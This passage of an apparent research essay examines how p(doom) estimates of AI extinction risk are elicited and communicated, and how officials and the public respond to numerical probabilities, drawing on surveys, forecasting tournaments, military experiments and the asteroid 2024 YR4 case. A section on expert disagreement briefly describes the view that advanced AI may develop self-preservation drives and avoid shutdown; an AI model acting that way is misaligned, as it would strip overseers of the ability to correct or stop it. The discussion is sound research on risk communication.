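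The first answer is 600,000 times the second. A 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 164 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. No anchor in the table above had an effect nearly as large. The survey changed both the scale and the comparison events, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed a follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When FRI removed the least likely of the comparison events, several people chose the new lowest number. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low. If they only mean that, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" express the same attitude, and neither is a probability they would bet on.

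Karger's other example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he paraphrases the exchange, a New York Times journalist asked for her p(doom), and Khan said that she was an optimist, would lean towards a low figure, and put it at 15%. A headline writer could truthfully report that a senior official saw a 15% chance of human extinction without telling readers that she meant it as reassurance.

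Surveys by Rethink Priorities suggest the same. In April 2023, it gave Americans a verbal scale and estimated that 66% of the population thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, it asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15%. The question and the sample both changed between the surveys, but public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two months. Despite the 15% median, Rethink Priorities estimated from the June survey that 68% of Americans worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects on their daily lives.

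FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* suggests that asking people for a probability can inflate their estimate, because they treat tiny probabilities as zero in most situations but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Asking for a percentage may add to this, because people mostly use percentages for events with a reasonable chance of happening and have little practice writing "0.000003%".

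Experts' answers also change with the wording. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% for the broad question about extinction or disempowerment and 10% for the narrow one about human inability to control AI. A consistent person would not give the narrow question a higher probability, since the broad one covers every catastrophe it does. However, different people answered the two questions, and researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a few answers could have tipped a median from 5% to 10%. The difference is also far smaller than the one FRI found, and nobody has published a test of whether AI experts would also give far lower answers on a "1 in X" scale.

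Conditions built into a question also affect the estimates people give. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment was if AI development continued unimpeded. The median among 89 attendees was 70% after the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. But the attendees had chosen to come, had just spent the evening on the subject, and were told to assume that nobody would slow AI down.

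These results weaken the claim that a number shows how concerned somebody is. A person may feel the same about AI while giving a p(doom) of 15%, 2% or 1 in 30 million to different pollsters. Karger says people's views on what to do might also vary a lot with the format, or not at all.

### Telling people that experts agree

Campaigners can also use a number to state how many experts agree. Climate researchers have tested this more thoroughly than anyone else, usually with the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) reported that the message raised Americans' estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. They argued that these higher estimates then led to small increases in belief, worry and support for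 action.

The last step, increased support for action, is the weakest. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people form beliefs about science, reanalysed the data and objected that people who had seen the message did not support action significantly more than people who had not. Van der Linden and colleagues inferred the increase from a series of correlations between attitudes, which can look convincing even if the message has no measurable effect on support for action.

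A much larger test supports some of each side's case. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the message in online samples totalling 10,527 people. It raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Its effects on different beliefs about climate change ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, and its effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish confidently from zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

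Some participants also saw a second figure, that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, but it added nothing to the effect of the first. This suggests that reporting how many experts feel urgency may do little to create it, though many participants had been hearing for years that climate change was a crisis. Both messages had more effect on people who had underestimated the agreement or were less familiar with the message. Much of the public is in that position on AI, so a first consensus message about AI might have more effect.

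Finding a claim that AI experts agree on is difficult. A quarter of the researchers behind a median p(doom) of 10% put the risk at 1% or lower, so the median does not represent a consensus. Experts agree more on whether the problem deserves attention. In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A message based on that finding would be closer to the climate message than one based on a median, and would not need a probability of extinction.

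### Why AI experts disagree

FRI ran a tournament in 2022 whose participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although FRI offered rewards for good arguments. The tournament was designed to study persuasion, but it also tested anchoring, because the two groups' estimates would have ended up close together if hearing another person's number reliably pulled people towards it.

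FRI later brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The table covers both projects and uses the figures Karger gave to Rodriguez and Harris.

| Forecast | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, start of tournament | 0.5% | 6% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, end of tournament | 0.38% | 3% |
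| AI catastrophe by 2100, later project | 0.1% | 25% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, later project | 90% | 88% |
| Severe AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years, later project | 30% | 40% |

The specialists' figure halved during the tournament, which narrowed their gap with the superforecasters from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but their figure was still about eight times as high. Karger warns against drawing strong conclusions from the change, because news during the tournament may have made the specialists less worried. Anchoring seems to have little effect on people who already have a settled view and must defend it.

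The last two rows suggest that the groups in the later project disagreed mainly about timing. Both expected AI to overtake human thinking this century, and both saw a substantial chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. The sceptics considered the danger remote in time, but a reader who knew only that one side said 25% and the other 0.1% would think they considered it imaginary. Some precautions make sense whichever group is right about the timing.

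Field offers a different explanation. He found that AI experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think people can switch it off if it goes wrong and others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest regard advanced AI as an agent that may develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety literature. Sixty-three percent of all respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown.

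The survey cannot establish that sceptics would worry more if they read more about AI safety, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about it. Field also got replies from about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from one fellowship programme. Still, his clusters suggest that a percentage leaves out what the experts are really arguing about, since a listener can't tell from "10%" whether the speaker thinks of AI as a tool or as an agent.

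### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want policymakers to disregard these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. A forecast can supply such a reason if it rests on past cases or on a well-tested theory. Astronomers can forecast asteroid strikes both ways, by counting earlier impacts and calculating orbits. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases or well-tested theory to use, so they must rely on judgment.

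A forecaster's judgment can still be good enough if their past forecasts have been accurate. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accuracy on elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey of AI researchers because he thought it was written from the perspective of people who expect doom. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether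 most researchers consider the risk a concern, and that a survey can measure this.

Critics of numerical forecasts have made similar arguments about world politics for decades, and Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested them in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The researchers analysed 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Most of the forecasts were based on judgment. The researchers made them less precise, to imitate the use of words instead of numbers, and checked whether this made them less accurate.

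On a scale with seven equal steps, the lowest step covers 0% to about 14%, so forecasts of 2% and 12% would both be rounded to around 7%. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts in this way consistently made them less accurate, which suggests that the finer distinctions carried information. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used the categories recommended to American intelligence analysts. The loss was not confined to very high or low probabilities or to events in the near future, and forecasters did not need to be highly educated or good with numbers to make such fine distinctions.

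This refutes the general claim that numbers based on judgment merely express feelings, but it does not validate p(doom) estimates. The forecasters answered questions that were resolved between 2011 and 2015, and each person in the analysis had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Nobody has a comparable record of resolved forecasts about human extinction. The questions also had to be precise enough for a judge to record the outcome, and many p(doom) statements are not.

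A forecaster's good record gives some reason to trust her when she says 60% rather than 40%, but very little when she says 1% rather than 0.01%. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and she says 1%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so if the event does not happen, her penalty is only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. She could exaggerate the chance of every rare event a hundredfold for years without damaging her record.

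Karger defends the estimates without arguing that they are accurate. He says that people who debate extinction policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and that stating a figure exposes this assumption to challenge. He also says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. This is a good argument for asking experts for numbers and comparing them, but a weaker one for putting a single number in a public warning, where the audience cannot see the assumptions behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to object to a policy that is justified at a 10% risk but not at 1%, because no existing method can distinguish the two.

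### Conflicting experts and admitted uncertainty

Listeners may react to the disagreement as well as to the figures. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), Michael Smithson compared two sources that agree on a vague message with two that give precise but contradictory messages. People preferred the vague agreement and considered the conflicting sources less credible, even when the information was equivalent.

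For AI, two experts would be vague if both put the risk "between 5% and 25%", and in conflict if one said 5% and the other said 25%. A listener who weighs the experts equally should learn much the same from either pair, but Smithson's evidence suggests that the conflicting pair will lose more credibility. News coverage usually resembles the conflicting version, because journalists list individual estimates. Field mentions a range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Researchers who want to keep the public's trust might do better to publish a joint range than separate percentages.

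*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, less than many communicators fear. Most of the fall occurred when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range reduced trust little.

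Hinton has expressed his uncertainty both as a range, "10% to 20%", and in words, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The verbal statement admits far more uncertainty than anything van der Bles and colleagues tested. The numbers in their experiments also described the present and came from measurement. A statistician's range for migration reflects the limits of good data, and readers may be less forgiving of uncertainty when there are no data.

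None of these studies measured urgency. Lower trust in a source would probably reduce support for the policies it recommends, but uncertainty could also make people more cautious. A reader who hears that experts disagree over whether the risk is 1% or 50% may decide that nobody is in control, and find that more frightening than an agreed estimate of 10%.

### Arguments about the number instead of the danger

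People who already follow the debate seem to focus on a contested figure itself. Karger describes exchanges in the 2022 tournament in which an expert cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The two could go back and forth without making progress. Participants made more progress on other questions, when they argued about what might happen instead of whose number to trust. They pointed out facts that their opponents had overlooked, and some changed their forecasts.

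A dispute over a number can also become a dispute over the people who produced it. Scientific American discusses at length AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. According to Axios, many commentators called Hubinger's post a communications blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear before it sold shares to the public. Neither reaction has much to do with whether AI is dangerous. But the post also claimed that AI could kill everyone, which would have raised suspicions of marketing even without a percentage.

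Newcomers may respond differently. Axios reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard the estimates as a safety alarm, and that many were shocked to learn that researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. To them, the existence of a number implied that insiders took the possibility seriously enough to calculate it. That would draw their attention to the danger, at least until they encountered the argument about where the number came from.

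No published experiment has directly tested whether a contested number distracts people from the risk. Researchers could show people Hubinger's warning, followed by a critic who attacks either the 10% or the idea that AI could escape control, and ask them to write down their thoughts. If the number is a distraction, people who read the attack on the 10% would write more about statistics and less about AI. Support for regulation might still be the same in both groups. Karger suspects that forecasters whose estimates differ tenfold would still agree on some policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, but his tournament asked them for probabilities, not policy preferences.

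## Studies and cases of officials who were given numbers

Officials, unlike ordinary voters, can fund a programme, order a raid or draft a rule, so a number could matter more in a briefing than in a headline. Several experiments have tested how officials respond to probabilities and other figures, though the decisions concerned military operations and public spending, not AI. In the study closest to the question of p(doom), numbers made people more cautious about a proposed action. That could help or hurt the case for regulating AI, depending on whether officials see the proposed action as developing AI or regulating it.

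### Raids and drone strikes described in words or numbers

American intelligence agencies have mostly avoided numerical probabilities. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) cites a review of National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which 96% of the key judgments stated likelihood in terms with no clear numerical equivalent. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Critics of numbers fear "illusions of rigor". They worry that a commander who hears "65 percent" may think the estimate is more scientific than it is, and then take a risk she would otherwise have refused or stop looking for better information.

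*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), the published version of the same study, tested this fear on 407 national security officials enrolled in two military education programmes. About 62% were active-duty American officers, at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, 13% were foreign officers, and 25% were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. More than 95% of the students who received the survey responded. Another 3,017 Americans took part through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

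In the first experiment, 208 officials at the National War College read three fictional scenarios: a raid to rescue hostages in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen, and support for local security forces in Afghanistan. Some officials read every likelihood as one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", and the others read percentages. They then rated their support for the action, and for waiting until more information came in, on seven-point scales. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. The neutral version of the hostage rescue gave these likelihoods:

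| Event | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected compound | likely | 65% |
| Special forces can rescue them alive, if they are there | very likely | 80% |
| The militants wound or kill American soldiers | even chance | 50% |
| The raid accidentally wounds or kills civilians | unlikely | 35% |
| The militants kill the hostages if the raid fails | almost certain | 95% |

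An official with the numbers can multiply the first two and find that the raid has a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages. If told only "likely" and "very likely", the same official couldn't do this calculation and could easily think the odds were much better than even.

The next table shows how much support changed when numbers replaced words. All the differences among the online participants were statistically significant, but only the first was significant among the War College officials.

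| Scenario | War College officials | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| Hostage rescue, all versions | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Aid to local forces, all versions | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All scenarios | −0.10 | −0.45 |

Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the neutral hostage scenario. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Each difference is nearly half a standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording.

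Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision makers less willing to support risky actions and more receptive to gathering information. For officials, the finding about risky actions depends on a single scenario. The evidence there is strong because three separate samples gave similar results, but the War College officials' support for either the drone strike or the aid did not clearly change. The data count heavily against illusions of rigor, since numbers did not consistently raise support in any scenario or make participants hurry. Participants were also slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their decisions with numbers than with words, so the percentages probably did not simply confuse them.

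Part of the effect may have arisen because the words conveyed different odds from the numbers. Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase to a percentage near the middle of its step on the seven-step scale, so "unlikely" became 35%. But they also cite an analysis by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz that puts the typical reading of "unlikely" at about 16%, "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%. With those readings, the verbal scenario describes a 59% chance of rescue and a 16% chance of harming civilians, compared with 52% and 35% in the numerical scenario. A reader who cared only about the odds would then prefer the raid described in words. However, the participants saw the phrases laid out in order, which may have brought their readings closer to the intended percentages.

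People can also interpret vague words to fit what they already want, which would explain why the effect was largest in the neutral scenarios, where the decision was close. An official who already favours a raid can take "likely" as encouragement. An official who favours rapid AI development can take Christiano's "meaningful risk" to mean a small one, but has less room to reinterpret 10%.

### Estimates that officials make themselves

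Officials also have to estimate probabilities themselves, and in a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, estimates given as numbers were less accurate than those given as phrases. The War College officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Some answered with percentages and others with the seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues put all the answers on a common scale and scored them by squared error, so lower scores were better.

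Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than officials who used phrases. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. The main reason was overconfidence. On average, the officials' estimates were 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. Someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80% on the American intelligence scale. Officials had this problem even though they were better at the task overall than the online participants, with 98% of them doing better than random guessing, compared with 81%.

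The officials' penalty fell to 6% when Friedman and colleagues scored the phrases by their everyday meanings. The penalty also came mostly from the weakest forecasters, and the difference between words and numbers was not statistically significant in the better half of each sample. It is also unclear whether numbers changed how anyone thought, because having only seven phrases to choose from may just make extreme answers harder to give.

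Training seems to help. Friedman and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme in which one-hour sessions markedly reduced overconfidence. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

An untrained official who has to give p(doom) as a percentage may therefore give a more extreme answer than her knowledge supports. If she thinks extinction is improbable, she might say 1%, when "very unlikely" could also have meant 10%. The experiment is only a loose guide here, because its questions were mostly about facts that somebody could look up, and its scoring grouped all probabilities from 0% to about 14% together.

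### Which option counts as the action

In the hostage scenario, the raid is the action and waiting is the default. AI policy has no such obvious default. A legislator may see a licensing law or a moratorium as the action and continued development as the default. If numbers make her warier of acting, hearing "10%" instead of "a serious risk" will lead her to put off the law and ask for more research. For a regulator who must approve each new system before its release, the release is the risky action, so the same caution would lead him to withhold approval.

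Both readings fit the results, but the experiment supports one better than the other. Its numbers described the proposed action: the chance that the raid would succeed and the chances of various harms if it went ahead. P(doom), the chance that building more powerful AI will kill everyone, describes continued development in the same way, but not a moratorium. The equivalent for a moratorium would be an estimate that it has, say, a 40% chance of holding. By this analogy, a p(doom) should reduce support for development, and campaigners for a moratorium should worry more about estimates of whether it would work than about p(doom). The analogy is weaker if officials don't see development as something they are deciding on.

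Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers made people more cautious. Numbers may have led people to consider the risks more carefully, or people may dislike basing decisions on numerical judgments. Careful consideration would turn officials against whichever option had the worse odds, but a dislike of numerical judgments would favour whatever the default is. A p(doom) would then slow regulation in a country that lets companies build what they like and slow development in one that requires permission.

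Receptiveness to more information is equally ambiguous. Waiting makes sense when the information will arrive in time and the delay does little harm. During a hostage crisis, delay may give the captors time to move or kill their prisoners. Companies keep training more capable AI systems while officials study the risk, so officials who wait for better estimates are also letting that training continue, unless someone orders a pause.

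### Sensitivity to the size of a programme's impact

Officials who want to act still have to judge how much a policy is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether the value officials place on a programme scales with its effects. They invited 1,469 people and surveyed 191, all employees of 22 American federal agencies whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Most were senior. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

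The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. For example, an advertisement might get people to click on a link to a health group, and 1 in 100 of those who clicked would join. Toma and Bell used these figures to calculate each programme's impact, which varied up to a thousandfold. They then estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in a programme's valuation for each 1% change in its impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that valuations rose in proportion to impact.

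The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. Summers and colleagues found almost the same figure, 0.32, for deaths in wars. Toma and Bell also ran the experiment on 500 members of the American public, whose elasticity was 0.21, which implies that a thousandfold increase in impact raised their valuations about fourfold. The difference between the officials' and the public's elasticities was not statistically significant.

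The distinction between final outcomes and intermediate steps is the closest this study comes to a probability, because an intermediate step has only some chance of leading to the result that matters. Officials' elasticity for this distinction was 0.23 and the public's was 0.08, so making the final result ten times as likely would multiply an official's valuation by about 1.7 and an ordinary person's by about 1.2. If officials treated p(doom) the same way, they would value removing a 10% risk of extinction less than twice as much as removing a 1% risk. The programmes had nothing to do with catastrophes, so fear can't explain this insensitivity, which probably comes from how hard the judgment is.

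Toma and Bell tested two aids, and the results support this explanation. One aid showed two versions of a programme side by side, and it raised the officials' elasticity by 0.26, to 0.59. The other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, using only figures the officials already had. It raised the elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53. Rearranging the same facts should not have changed the officials' sensitivity if its low level had reflected what they wanted. The version published in 2024 reports an average gain of 0.20 for officials and 0.21 for the public. In the public sample, using both aids together almost tripled the elasticity, to about 0.60.

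The aids worked mainly by lowering what people would pay for weak programmes, and barely changed how they valued the strongest ones. The effect did not last, and officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive when they next judged a programme without one. An equivalent for AI would show an official a 1% risk next to a 10% risk, or a policy's cost per expected life saved. On this evidence, it might make the 1% risk look smaller without raising her concern about the 10% risk. The calculator would also hide a serious weakness, since its output would depend on a p(doom) that nobody can check.

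### Good news, wide margins and real decisions

Officials usually have an opinion before they see a number, so its effect depends partly on how they combine the two. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this with 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers in national governments, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of cash payments or school meals on school enrolment. They then saw hypothetical study results that were on average better or worse than they had expected, and assigned probabilities again. The results were shown with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none.

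Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. They also gave too little weight to the margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after seeing six typical studies, a participant would think a programme raised enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would say 4.1. The participant would also be overconfident, with a range of plausible values 31% narrower than the unbiased person's. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, researchers and online workers.

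By the same habit, an official who hopes AI will turn out to be safe might change their view more on hearing LeCun's estimate of nearly zero than on hearing Yampolskiy's 99%. The experiment does not establish this, because its good news was that a programme to help children worked, and news of a smaller danger may not affect officials as strongly. Neglecting margins of error would matter more directly, because an official who remembered the median from the latest survey of AI researchers, but not how widely their answers varied, would be far too certain about what the experts think.

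The same people did respond to uncertainty when money was involved. Vivalt and Coville let participants divide a small sum between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Larger estimated effects raised the share for cash payments by 7.1 percentage points. Wider margins of error cut that share by 8.4 points and raised the share for further research by 5.7 points. The shift toward research resembles the extra interest in waiting that Friedman and colleagues found, although here the cause was the uncertainty around a number.

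In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's association of municipalities and found that telling mayors about research supporting reminder letters to taxpayers raised adoption of the letters by 10 percentage points. The mayors received templates for the letters along with the findings. A mayor who is told that extinction has a 10% chance receives no comparable measure that she can readily carry out.

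### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In 1961 President Kennedy was considering a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but told the president in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their report, later said he and his colleagues had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable, and he approved the landing. Cuban forces defeated the exiles within days.

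Kent had met the same misunderstanding a decade earlier with "serious possibility", but this time the results were worse. The case shows that the person who most needs a pessimistic estimate can miss it when it is put in words. It also fits the hostage experiment, in which officials favored a risky operation more when they read about it in words rather than numbers. But it cannot show that "30 percent" would have stopped Kennedy. He had other reasons to go ahead, including political pressure to act against Castro, and he might have thought a 30% chance worth taking. Gray also gave his explanation after the operation had failed, when he had reason to say that he had meant to warn the president.

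### Conflicting percentages before the bin Laden raid

President Obama received conflicting numerical estimates in 2011, when he was deciding whether to send special forces to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. The CIA's deputy director put the probability that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). A week after the raid, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview. According to other accounts, he concluded that it was basically a coin toss.

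The case shows that a leader can hear conflicting probabilities, settle on a figure near the middle and still act on the intelligence. One possible reason is that the disagreement did not affect the choice. If a raid was worth the danger at 40%, it was also worth it at 60%.

Nobody knows what Obama would have done if his advisers had said only that bin Laden was "probably" there. The disputed figure was the chance of finding him, and an empty compound would have been a serious embarrassment, whereas a failed raid in the experiment would almost certainly have killed the hostages. Participants generally opposed the raid in the pessimistic version, where the chance that the hostages were present was 50%, close to Obama's figure. The probability alone evidently does not determine whether people will act.

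### The one-percent doctrine

Vice President Dick Cheney gave almost no weight to the size of a probability when considering how to respond to a possible nuclear threat. Journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes a November 2001 briefing in which intelligence officers told Cheney about reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if this were certain.

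Taken literally, Cheney's rule goes further than any of the weighting curves in the experiments on shocks and money. It gives a 1% chance a weight of 1, while the flattest version of Prelec's formula, with α at zero, gives every probability between 0% and 100% a weight of 0.37. Suppose a bomb would kill 500,000 people. A 1% chance of it amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, which could easily justify an investigation or hard diplomatic pressure on Pakistan. A war that killed 100,000 people would be justified if the bomb were certain, but not if its chance were 1%. Treating the two probabilities alike removes the information an official needs to choose between these responses.

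Cheney's defenders could say that he was setting a threshold, and that a government cannot wait for proof that may come only when a city is destroyed. That is a reasonable defence of taking a 1% chance seriously, but it does not explain why a government should respond to it as if it were a certainty. Still, the remark is weak evidence of the emotional probability neglect that Sunstein describes. It comes from one journalist's account of a conversation two months after the attacks of 11 September, and the account doesn't show whether Cheney spoke out of fear or had a considered view about nuclear terrorism. Historians also disagree about how far such reasoning, rather than other motives, led to the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

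Cheney's doctrine pushed towards action, but officials in the hostage experiment were less willing to act when given numbers. This may be because the numbers described different risks. Cheney's 1% was the chance of a threat, and he compared it with the danger of doing nothing. The officials at the War College and Air University were considering the chance that their own operation would fail. An official who applied Cheney's rule to Hubinger's 10% would have to treat extinction from AI as certain and accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it.

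### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and thresholds set in advance

Governments have agreed on a different way to use asteroid impact probabilities. In December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid they estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the calculated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and the European Space Agency's at 2.8%. Within about a week, new observations had lowered both to far below 0.01%.

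Two UN-endorsed groups formed by space agencies and observatories had already agreed on what should happen at such figures. The International Asteroid Warning Network coordinates observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group prepares options for deflecting an asteroid. Their criteria combine the probability of impact with the asteroid's size and, for the later steps, the time left.

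| Step | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning network notifies governments | above 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| The advisory group starts planning space missions | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |

2024 YR4 clearly met the first set of criteria, and the warning network issued its notification on 29 January. It might have met the second, depending on its true size, so astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure it. Its impact probability never came near the 10% needed for the third. The advisory group discussed the asteroid in February, but the risk disappeared before the group had reason to recommend a mission.

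A threshold lets officials decide how much probability justifies each step, and who will take it, before anyone is frightened or any particular country is in the asteroid's path. When an estimate arrives, they only have to check whether it exceeds the threshold. The first steps, notification and more telescope time, also cost very little compared with a space mission or an evacuation. A 1% chance therefore gets a prompt response without being treated as a certainty, which avoids the problem with Cheney's doctrine. Thresholds also limit the damage from psychic numbing and probability neglect, because the response doesn't depend on anyone feeling three times as worried at 3% as at 1%.

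The case of 2024 YR4 is not evidence that the number made anyone feel more urgency. The figure triggered a procedure that would have gone ahead whatever the officials felt, and the steps involved required no sacrifice from anyone. A probability of 12% might have been a much harder test of the system, because governments would have had to spend money preparing for a disaster that would probably not happen.

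The asteroid estimate also has qualities that p(doom) lacks. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated their figures separately from the same kind of observations and got similar results. Early observations left a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and Earth took up a small part of that band. The figures rose in February because new observations narrowed the band and Earth's share of it grew, not because the asteroid was becoming more dangerous. Eventually the band became too narrow to include Earth. Astronomers could tell officials in advance that the probability would likely rise for a while and then drop to almost zero.

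No such series of measurements will settle a dispute over p(doom). When Hubinger gave his estimate, governments had no agreed list of steps for a 10% chance of extinction from AI. To write one, they would have to specify whose estimate counts and how to ask for it, since the question format can change the answer. American graduates' median answer was above 1% in one of the Forecasting Research Institute's two formats and below 1% in the other. Governments could instead tie each step to something outsiders can test, such as whether an AI system can carry out a dangerous task without help. Officials would then be acting on a measured capability rather than a probability of catastrophe.

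## Message tests about AI catastrophe

A short search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly varied whether a warning about AI catastrophe included a probability, or how large the probability was. The search did not cover news archives, and campaign groups may have run private tests, so such an experiment could exist. Researchers have, however, tested other messages about AI catastrophe.

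The closest experiment varied a date instead of a probability. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI and jobs in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they randomly varied the forecast each person read. The forecasts put the arrival of "transformative AI", which could automate work from nursing to software engineering, at dates from 2026 to 2060. People who read earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or whether they supported government responses such as retraining.

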